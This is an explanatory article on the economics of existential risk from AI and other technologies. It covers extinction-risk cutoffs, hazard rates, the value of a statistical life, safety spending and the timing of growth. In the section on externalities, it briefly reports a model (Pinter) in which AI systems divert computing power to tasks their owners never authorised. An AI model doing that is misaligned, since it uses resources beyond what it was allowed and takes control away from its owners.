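# Should the Risk of Catastrophe Reduce Investment in the Technology That Causes It?

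## What it means to forgo investment in a dangerous technology

Forgoing investment in a technology means withholding money, research effort or computing power that would otherwise have gone into it. Funders routinely do this when a project seems unlikely to work or to make money. The decision is harder when the technology may well work and may make people much richer and healthier, but may also kill everyone. Nuclear technology and biotechnology raised this problem in the twentieth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current case.

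The worst outcome at stake is an existential catastrophe, an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term for the chance of harm on a vast scale, whether or not people could recover. A pandemic that killed 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

Forgoing investment in a dangerous technology can also lead to deaths it would have prevented. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Among 8 billion people, that would save 40 million lives a year, so a year's delay would lead to roughly that many deaths. Jones also argues that the gains probably can't be separated from the danger, because an AI strong enough to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten human existence.

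### Who is deciding

A society chooses how fast to develop a technology, a funder or company chooses which projects to pay for, and an investor chooses what to own. Because these are different decisions, all three can agree on the size of the danger and still disagree about whether to invest less.

A society, acting through its government, can in principle count every gain and every death. Economists usually represent it as a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's wellbeing. Jones's planner decides how long to run an AI that brings both fast growth and a chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise ask how much existential risk is acceptable in return for faster growth in consumption. No real government is such a planner, and real citizens differ in how much risk they would accept. In *At what point do we decide AI's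 risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones notes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries may also accept more danger than people in rich ones, because an extra thousand dollars improves their lives more.

A funder controls one budget among many and should consider the difference that budget makes. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more effective. Discoveries come sooner, which makes people healthier and richer. But one of the discoveries that comes sooner lets individuals engineer powerful new bioweapons, perhaps before anyone has a defence. Without the grants, attacks with these weapons would have come later, or possibly not at all.

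A company has the same problem and must also make money. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, told prospective shareholders that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also acknowledged that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

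Investors read that warning and bought anyway. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The buyers may still have believed the warning. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents largely wrote from Chen's outline, describes a household that buys AI shares because AI may take away its wages. The shares would gain value if that happened, so they partly insure the household. But every portfolio would be worthless after human extinction, so the fear of extinction gives a purely self-interested investor little reason to prefer one share to another. It may be a reason to save less and spend more now.

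Portfolio choices also affect the technology less directly than budgets do. A company receives money when investors buy newly issued shares, but not when they buy existing shares from other shareholders. Those purchases may still help hold up the price at which the company can sell new shares later.

### Stop, delay, redirect or continue

The choice is wider than yes or no. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing power into making its models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Those shares give each of the possible responses a concrete form:

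| Response | What happens to the laboratory's computing power |
|---|---|
| Stop | Capability research falls from 50 percent to zero, for good |
| Delay | Capability research falls to zero, or to a lower share, and later resumes |
| Redirect | Some of the 50 percent, say 20 points, moves to safety research; the total stays the same |
| Continue | The shares stay as they are |

Stopping investment gives up all the benefits still to come. It also leaves any danger from existing systems in place, and it removes the danger from stronger ones only if nobody else builds them.

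Delaying a technology gives up less than forgoing it permanently, but the delay has to bring some benefit. Current proposals for pacing AI, which means deliberately slowing it without stopping it for good, rest on the hope that safety research will use the time well. Gan distinguishes two pauses that halt capability research equally. In one, all the computing power goes to customers and the laboratory learns nothing about safety. In the other, the half of computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research, raising its share from 5 to 55 percent. Waiting can also have option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, because a society that waits can still go ahead next year but may be unable to turn back once it has.

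Redirecting investment seems to give up the least, since the total stays the same. But someone has to tell dangerous research from protective research, and the mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could. In a passage that Clancy quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...". He expected any such division to break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that a few years may be enough, because if a transformative technology such as advanced AI could arrive soon, having the defence a few years before the weapon might matter a great deal.

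The case for continuing to invest rests on the technology's benefits and, for some developers, on safety. In a letter to shareholders quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic's founders said they started the company in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. The safety argument holds only if the technology would arrive about as soon, and in worse hands, without them.

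### Weighing a small chance of a very large loss

Economists usually begin with expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $10,000.

When a danger lasts, the total chance of catastrophe depends on the length of exposure, so one probability is not enough. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 40 years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 67 percent, which leaves a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. The total is less than 40 percent because the later years carry a risk only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The unit of time also matters, and Gan calculates that a hazard rate of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent within a year.

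To compare deaths with income, economists put a dollar value on a life, based on what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If people will each give up $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10,000 divided by 1/1,000, or $10 million. Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American. Spread over 40 remaining years, it comes to $250,000 per year of life, about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

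Governments use such values routinely. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets one for judging the benefit of preventing deaths. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Mortality Valuation In Policy Assessment* (2026) gives the example of fuel-efficiency rules, which may make driving more expensive and city air less deadly. But economists measured these values from people's choices about small risks. Hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million, and applying the figure to the death of everybody at once takes it well beyond those choices.

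The value of a statistical life also helps to show why a company and society can judge the same project differently. Suppose a project would earn a company $1 billion and add a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which at $10 million each comes to $80 billion. If the company has 5,000 employees and owners, their own share of that toll is $50,000. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide. On these invented numbers, the project is excellent for the company even though it is terrible for the world. Pinter (2026) models this gap in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In his model, AI systems divert computing power to tasks that their owners never authorised, and a loss that hits everyone becomes more likely as the total diverted rises. Each investor allows for the possible loss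 but takes its probability as given, because one firm's contribution to the total is negligible.

Extra income is worth less to people who already have a lot of money. Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), measures how fast that value falls. In the standard formula, each doubling of someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a half if γ is 1, and to a quarter if γ is 2. It is called risk aversion because it also determines which gambles a person will accept. Someone with a γ of 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that will either double or halve her consumption for life, while someone with a γ of 2 turns it down. A dangerous technology that promises great wealth is a similar gamble, except that the bad outcome is death instead of halved consumption.

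The discount rate determines how much less future benefits count than present ones. At 3 percent a year, $100 a century from now counts as about $5 today, and at 5 percent it counts as 76 cents. Rates in this range are common in economics, but they give odd results when the benefits are lives. The Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) points out that at 5 percent, one person alive now outweighs 8 billion people living five centuries from now.

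The real interest rate is what savers earn after inflation. If a bond pays 5 percent and prices rise by 2 percent, the real rate is about 3 percent. People who expect to be far richer in ten years, or to die before then, have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them a higher real rate.

### Why extinction is not an ordinary loss

Recessions, wars and most pandemics share a feature that economists seldom need to mention, which is that somebody is left to recover. The Australian Treasury lecture puts the difference into a formula for the value of the future:

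W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and E denotes the expected value of the whole expression. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. An ordinary disaster lowers consumption for a while but leaves S at 1. Extinction sets S to 0 at every later date, and no growth in consumption can make up for that.

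Liability and insurance, the usual remedies for risk, both fail when a catastrophe strikes everyone. Courts can order a polluter to compensate the neighbours, but extinction leaves nobody to pay or be paid. Insurance works for house fires because about one house in 300 burns in a given year, so an insurer can calculate the premium and pay for the one fire out of the other 299 premiums. If every house burned at once, there would be no unaffected policyholders whose premiums could cover the losses. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to its investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. That warning concerns a disaster with survivors who could file claims, unlike extinction.

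Extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake, so people can learn about the danger only from lesser accidents or from theory. By contrast, engineers learned to build safer bridges and aircraft partly from the ones that failed, and a government can repeal a bad policy.

The people with the most to lose may be those not yet born. They cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, as the lecturer notes, and their interests count today only as much as living people choose. Philosophers disagree about how much those interests should count. On what Derek Parfit called the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. A person-affecting view holds that extinction harms only the people alive when it happens, since nobody can be wronged by never existing.

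This disagreement directly affects the calculation. Jones points out that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction exactly like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying and both come to 800 million expected deaths. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is far worse, because if 10 percent of the population dies, more than 7 billion people live on and have descendants. Adding a large value for those descendants makes any planner more cautious. An infinite value would go too far, because it would forbid any project with even the smallest chance of causing extinction, and would also forbid giving up any project that might help to prevent extinction in some other way.

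### What evidence can contribute

Defining these concepts does not give us their numerical values. Economic models show what follows if we assume certain values. Jones acknowledges that he made up the hazard rates in his simplest model, which he offers as a way to see which assumptions most affect the answer. Such a model can show, for example, that people disagree about AI policy because they assume different values of γ.

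Estimates of the probability of catastrophe come mainly from surveys and forecasting contests. Clancy uses forecasts of engineered pandemics from one such contest in an economic model of science funding. Surveys collect judgements, and judgements about human extinction can't be corrected against past records in the way an insurer can correct a bad estimate of the risk of house fires.

Market prices reveal something about the beliefs of people who stand to lose money by being wrong, but a single price combines many beliefs. A high price for AI shares may reflect hopes of profit or, as in Chen's household, a fear of losing one's wages. It carries little information about an event after which nobody can collect any returns.

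History is the only source of evidence on the effects of restraint in practice. Governments and scientists have paused, restricted and abandoned lines of work in nuclear technology and biotechnology, and the record can show what they gave up and whether others continued the work. But a long run without catastrophe may mean that the danger was small, that restraint worked, or that people were lucky. Whichever is true, only survivors can write history, so the record cannot include the worst outcome.

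## One-time choice models: how much extinction risk would faster growth be worth?

In the simplest economic models of this problem, a planner knows how large the danger is and decides only once. Jones presents two such models in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the first, the planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. In the second, the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never adopts it. The second model yields a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile.

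### How long to run a dangerous AI

Running the AI for T years raises each person's consumption from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the hazard rate, here the yearly chance of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount every year. If death counts as zero, the planner wants the largest possible value of

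e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

where u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets in a year from consumption c. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T.

One more year of AI adds g · c · u′(c) to yearly wellbeing, because consumption rises by a fraction g and u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar. The same year brings a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ · u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal. Rearranged, that condition is

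v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6.

Suppose the AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, and δ is 1 percent. Another year of AI is then worth an extra 10 percent of consumption in every year that people go on to live. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all of those years. People value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, so the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption for each year, and the planner keeps the AI running. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and the planner switches the AI off once that ratio, v, reaches 10.

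How rich they get first depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Today's consumption is set to 1. With γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so people are about 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction adds up to 33 percent. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk. With γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2 percent.

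If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost of the first year is already 12 percent of consumption. That exceeds the 10 percent gain, so for any γ of 1 or more the planner never switches the AI on. With γ = 1 and δ at 1 percent, the planner would run it for forty years. The decision changes at a hazard rate of 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. This sensitivity is uncomfortable because Jones thinks both 1 and 2 percent lie well within the range of reasonable uncertainty.

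### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

The effect of γ is easier to see in the wellbeing formulas. With γ = 1, yearly wellbeing is 6 + ln c, which is 6 today, reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer, and has no upper limit. With γ = 2, it is 7 − 1/c, which is also 6 today but stays below 7 however much people consume. Economists call this bounded utility, and it occurs whenever γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, growth can add less than 1 to today's yearly wellbeing, while death, which counts as 0, would remove all 6.

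The second model applies the same idea to a permanent choice. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year for ever. With it, growth is faster, but everyone may die at the moment of adoption. The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date, discounting later years. In Jones's baseline, the discount rate net of population growth, r, is 2 percent. With γ = 2, the total for each path is

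U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where the first term is what people would get at the upper limit of wellbeing and the second is the shortfall while they are still approaching it. Ordinary growth gives 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10 percent gives about 341.7. The planner accepts the gamble if the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 is greater than 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If the AI made consumption infinite on the first day, the total would be 350 and the cutoff 7.1 percent. An economy growing at 2 percent already gets most of the way to the limit, and the AI mainly gets it there sooner.

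The full set of cutoffs also includes cases in which the AI halves the death rate:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If the gamble offers infinite consumption and γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any extinction risk below 100 percent. Jones finds this unappealing and considers it a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

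### Longer lives and the discount rate

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff about sixfold when γ is 2, and almost fourteenfold when γ is 3. Extra consumption adds little utility because people are already near the upper limit, but an extra year of life is worth as much as the year before it. Cutting deaths from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent lowers r from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes the first term in the formula a third larger, about 467 instead of 350. Even without any growth, a planner would accept up to a 25 percent chance of extinction in exchange for a third more life, which is why the new cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close together.

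The size of the effect depends partly on Jones's assumption that the birth rate is constant. Under this assumption, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts all the additional people. Jones addresses this with an example in which the same number of people are born each year and lives become twice as long. The population still ends up twice as large, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since proposed a cutoff based on life expectancy.

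Whether caring more about the future makes a planner more cautious depends on what the technology is expected to do besides raising consumption. In the case of infinite consumption with γ = 2, Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points. If the AI does nothing for health, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because the distant future now counts for more and ordinary growth would have made it nearly as good without the AI. If the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the longer lives and larger population continue for ever and a patient planner gives them great weight.

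### Cutoffs a hundred times lower

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask almost the same question and find far stricter limits on acceptable risk. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit is about 0.001 percent with γ = 2 and 45 percent with γ = 1.

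The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after year 196 counts for about 0.28 percent of the total, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now. Few people would consider the two equally bad, and the comparison shows how much the planner's tolerance for late disasters depends on discounting.

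Most of the gap between the two sets of cutoffs comes from the value placed on life. Jones adjusts his wellbeing formula so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with what people pay for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead sets wellbeing to zero at a subsistence minimum and measures consumption as a multiple of it. The published cutoffs are consistent with starting consumption of roughly 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption when γ = 1.5. Valuing a year of life at six years of consumption instead, with the same growth rates, discount rate and γ, raises the cutoff from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

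The 0.28 percent figure is a poor guide to how much danger people would accept, because it depends on a value of life about seventy times higher than the one governments use. A more robust, qualitative result is that in both models, tolerance for extinction risk falls steeply as γ rises above 1.

### What is the right value of γ?

The economist Danial Lashkari, who commented on Jones's work at a conference, pointed out that the value of life provides some evidence about γ. (His slides are dated 2023 but discuss a paper from 2025.) As people get richer, they pay more to avoid the same risk of dying, and how fast this payment rises depends on γ. According to Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, studies find that a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 0.5 to 1 percent. That implies a γ between about 0.3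 and 0.8. With γ = 2, doubling income would more than quadruple the value of a life, but the studies suggest that it at most doubles.

Values of γ below 1 would change the results greatly. If γ = 0.5 in the first model, again with v = 6 today, the value of a year of life relative to consumption falls from 6 towards 2 as people get richer, and never reaches 10. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the planner would therefore never switch the AI off, although extinction would become almost certain in the long run.

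It would be rash to conclude that society should behave this way. The studies compare people at today's range of incomes, so they can't show what happens when everyone is 55 times richer. Wellbeing might rise steadily over that range and still level off beyond it. Other estimates of γ, which *The Economics of p(doom)* follows, mostly lie above 1. A more basic problem is that γ has to describe several attitudes that need not match: how people feel about gambles, how willing they are to have less now and more later, and how much extinction risk they would accept.

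The danger is at least as uncertain. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, a preference for options that do well even if the worst plausible probability is the true one. In the first model, an ambiguity-averse planner who thought δ might be anywhere from 1 to 2 percent would plan for 2 percent and leave the AI off even with γ = 1.

### A safe alternative, a single planner and a population that never recovers

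In these models, the world without AI grows at about 2 percent a year and carries no risk of extinction. If an ordinary future has dangers that AI could remove, such as engineered pandemics, the cutoff should be higher. Suppose that without AI there were a 5 percent chance of extinction from other causes, and that adopting AI eliminated it. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff would rise from 4.9 to about 9.6 percent. But AI could also make pandemics or nuclear war more likely, as *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges, which would lower the cutoff. Growiec and Prettner expect these other risks to be small compared with the danger from misaligned AI, but in some growth models stagnation is itself a serious danger.

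Modeling a single planner also leaves out disagreements that no cutoff can settle. In the first model, with γ = 2 and a hazard rate of 2 percent, the average American would leave the AI off. By the same formula, anyone consuming less than about 86 percent of the American average, a group that includes most of the world's population, would want to run it for a while. The people who actually decide may also be more willing to gamble, and *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that competition may push them to take even more risk. If they are free to ignore a cutoff of 5 percent, it won't limit the risk they take.

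Even in the second model, which counts future generations, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Births in the model are proportional to the existing population, so losing a tenth of the people today makes every later generation a tenth smaller. Real populations can recover from large losses, but not from extinction.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, make this difference precise. Let m be each person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the yearly chance of human extinction. A purely selfish person values the future as

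Σ (1 − m)^t (1 − M)^t u(c_t)

and has no reason to distinguish between the two risks, because either one ends her life. Someone who cares equally about her descendants values it as

Σ (1 + n)^t (1 − M)^t u(c_t)

where n is the growth rate of the family. If births exactly replace deaths, n is zero and only M remains. Suppose m is 1 percent and M is 0.1 percent. Extinction then accounts for about a tenth of the selfish person's discounting, but for all of the discounting by the person who cares about her descendants. Children provide a kind of insurance against individual death, and they provide none against extinction.

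The paradox in the title is that a higher M makes people more impatient. If the world may end soon, there is less reason to invest in anything that brings benefits later, and Growiec and Prettner argue that this includes preventing the end of the world. However, their equations treat M as a constant, so the argument works well for a danger that people can do nothing about. When spending can reduce the danger, a larger danger also increases the benefit of spending.

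The acceptable risk also depends on how the planner values additional people. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, supposes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If the planner values every additional person equally, the acceptable risk is 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in the original model. It is 36 percent if the value of population rises only with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent if it levels off as the value of consumption does when γ is greater than 1. Choosing among these assumptions is a moral judgment that can't be settled with economic data.

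harsimony also asks what would happen to a society that used such cutoffs repeatedly. A 4.9 percent gamble may be worth taking once. Taken ten times, it gives a 39 percent chance of extinction, and a 30 percent gamble taken ten times leaves less than a 3 percent chance of survival. This is a serious limitation if AI arrives as a series of increasingly capable systems, each of which requires a new decision.

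### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, assumes that companies will build the AI, so the choice becomes how much to spend on making it safer, rather than whether to use it. If a life is valued at $10 million, people would pay $100,000 each to remove a 1 percent chance of dying, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it.

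Those sums assume that the spending works. In the baseline model, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. He then runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from a range of 0 to 2 percent. The best rate of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In another 33 percent, it is zero, usually because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Jones also reports in the published chapter that spending at least 1 percent of GDP can be justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing.

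The baseline result in the January 2025 draft is hard to reconcile with the value of life the draft assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. At best it would halve a 1 percent risk, which is worth $50,000 a person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the calculation includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. If all ten years of lost consumption are included, a selfish planner with the baseline numbers should spend nothing.

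Spending can still be worthwhile, but whether it is depends more on the size of the risk and on whose lives count. With the other baseline numbers unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. It is also worthwhile at a 1 percent risk if later generations are given some weight. In one variant, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present one, and the draft's optimal spending rate rises to 29.5 percent of GDP. With ten years of costs, it would be about 4.9 percent.

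Nobody knows how well safety spending works. There is little experience from which to estimate what a year's GDP would achieve, so the figure is an assumption. Jones makes a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Lashkari replies that the deaths from Covid and the costs of preventing them were much easier to identify. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, where American spending on mitigation and prevention is about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

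The figure is still larger in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where even with γ = 1 the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. But consumption in that model grows by 30 percent a year, so people who gave up seven-eighths of it would be back at today's living standards in about seven years. The figure reflects what an extremely rich society could afford, so it is a poor guide to next year's safety budget.

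A more practical version of the argument starts from rules governments already apply. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17 percent risk over a century, or about 1.85 percent a decade. Since such a disaster would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident, a risk governments spend heavily to reduce.

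At the usual value of life, a programme that removed just one-thousandth of the estimated 1 percent risk would be worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion in total. This figure depends on the estimated probability, and the AI part of that estimate is largely judgement. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the programme would still be worth $3.4 billion.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their cost-benefit test. Longtermists, who place great weight on the distant future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. A policy based on that argument could require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and most voters would refuse. An ordinary cost-benefit test already supports better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories. Shulman and Thornley would have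 governments spend only as much as people now alive are willing to pay for projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

These proposals add protection without cutting investment in the dangerous technology. That is easier to do for vaccines than for AI. Lashkari notes that most leading proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. For example, requiring a company to test a model before releasing it may make the model safer but also delay it. Such a delay would also postpone growth and medical advances, so the planner has to choose safety spending and the pace of development together.

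## Timing models: does waiting make the technology safer?

A society that can choose when to develop a dangerous technology needs to know how the danger changes with time. State risk builds up with the time people spend at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals carry this kind of risk, because each year they exist brings another chance of nuclear war. Transition risk comes from each step to a new level, such as training an AI stronger than any before it. (Some papers call it step hazard.)

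Moving faster reduces state risk. Suppose a society has to get through a dangerous period that lasts 100 years at the usual pace of progress, with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.002 × 100), or about 18 percent. Doubling the pace shortens the period to 50 years and lowers the chance to about 9.5 percent.

Moving faster does not by itself change transition risk. If a transition takes ten steps, each with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18 percent whether the steps take a century or fifty years. But rushing may make each step riskier, for example because researchers have less time for tests. In the last column below, the risk of each step rises in proportion to the pace, so it is 1 percent at half the usual pace and 4 percent at double.

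| Pace of progress | State risk alone | State risk plus ten steps at 2% each | State risk plus ten steps that get riskier with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 45% | 39% |
| Usual | 18% | 33% | 33% |
| Double | 9.5% | 26% | 40% |

Going faster is always safer if rushing adds no risk, but if rushing does add risk, there is a safest pace, which in this example is close to the usual pace.

### Can economic growth pay for safety?

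Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that zero growth, which many models of dangerous technology assume is perfectly safe, still carries risk if any dangerous technology already exists. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

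An earlier version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), sets out the reasoning in full. In its simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A society that stays at today's level faces the same hazard rate forever, so catastrophe is certain eventually. If the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough as technology advances, advancing faster means fewer dangerous years. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and slowing down only postpones it.

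That leaves open why the hazard rate would ever fall, and the proposed answer is wealth. In a second model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A. A planner lets them consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard rate, and giving up consumption lowers it. The model assumes that β is greater than α, which means that a society could always lower the hazard rate by putting all its extra output into safety, without consuming less than before.

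At first people are poor, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the planner starts to buy safety, and keeps buying until the last dollar does equal good either way. From then on

δ = c^(1−γ) / (β · V)

where c is consumption and V is the value of civilisation's future. If γ is 2, V eventually levels off, and each further doubling of consumption then halves the hazard rate. Risk therefore rises and later falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve and have also described for pollution.

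The result requires γ to be greater than 1. With a lower γ, V keeps growing along with consumption, the hazard rate settles at a constant level, and humanity cannot survive for ever. The evidence Lashkari cites on the value of life suggests that γ is below 1, which counts somewhat against the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use other estimates, which are above 1.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead overnight would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump carried an extra transition risk of more than about 1.1 percent, it would do more harm than good.

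The planner also gives up a lot of consumption for safety. In the simulation, a century after the sacrifices begin, people consume at most 30 percent of what they could. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think the true figure is much higher, because the estimate omits the cost of regulation and of work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Even so, no government is on course to give up most of its country's output for safety.

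If policy is far from optimal, growth may help less or even do harm. Growiec and Prettner add in *The Economics of p(doom)* that safety spending may come too late if developers fix a powerful AI's goals before people recognise the danger. Competition between countries could also keep safety spending low, however rich people become.

Growth can also fail to bring safety if progress is unbalanced. Suppose the hazard rate is the level of a dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is calendar time. This factor might represent institutions that improve at their own speed. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and people may survive, but if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an example of this form to show that their result holds only when everything that affects safety speeds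 up together.

### Is the danger from AI mostly transition risk?

The main objection to the growth argument is that the worst danger comes from inventing new technology. Philosopher David Thorstad raised a related criticism of a 2020 version of the argument. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, that version tied existential risk to how much people consume, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Later versions address his criticism by making the hazard rate depend directly on technology, but they still leave out the danger of each new step in technology.

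Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat transition risk separately, by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Without any safety policy, acceleration lowers total transition risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ is exactly 1, and raises the risk if ζ is above 1. Jones's model of AI risk is a case with ζ = 1. With an optimal policy, and once safety spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

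ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

With the simulation's β of 2 and γ of 1.5, the limit is 5, so acceleration would reduce risk even if doubling the speed of progress multiplied the hazard rate by 16.

That limit is probably far too generous. It assumes that one safety effort protects against every experiment going on at the time. This is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, because every extra laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and say that acceleration would probably not lower transition risk in some other plausible models.

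In a passage from the latest version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that progress can be too fast for safety because of transition risk. But they put the safest growth rate above zero whenever there is some state risk. That rate may still be well below today's. If each of the ten steps in the earlier example had an 8 percent risk at the usual pace, and that risk still rose in proportion to speed, total risk would be 64 percent at the usual pace and 55 percent at half that pace.

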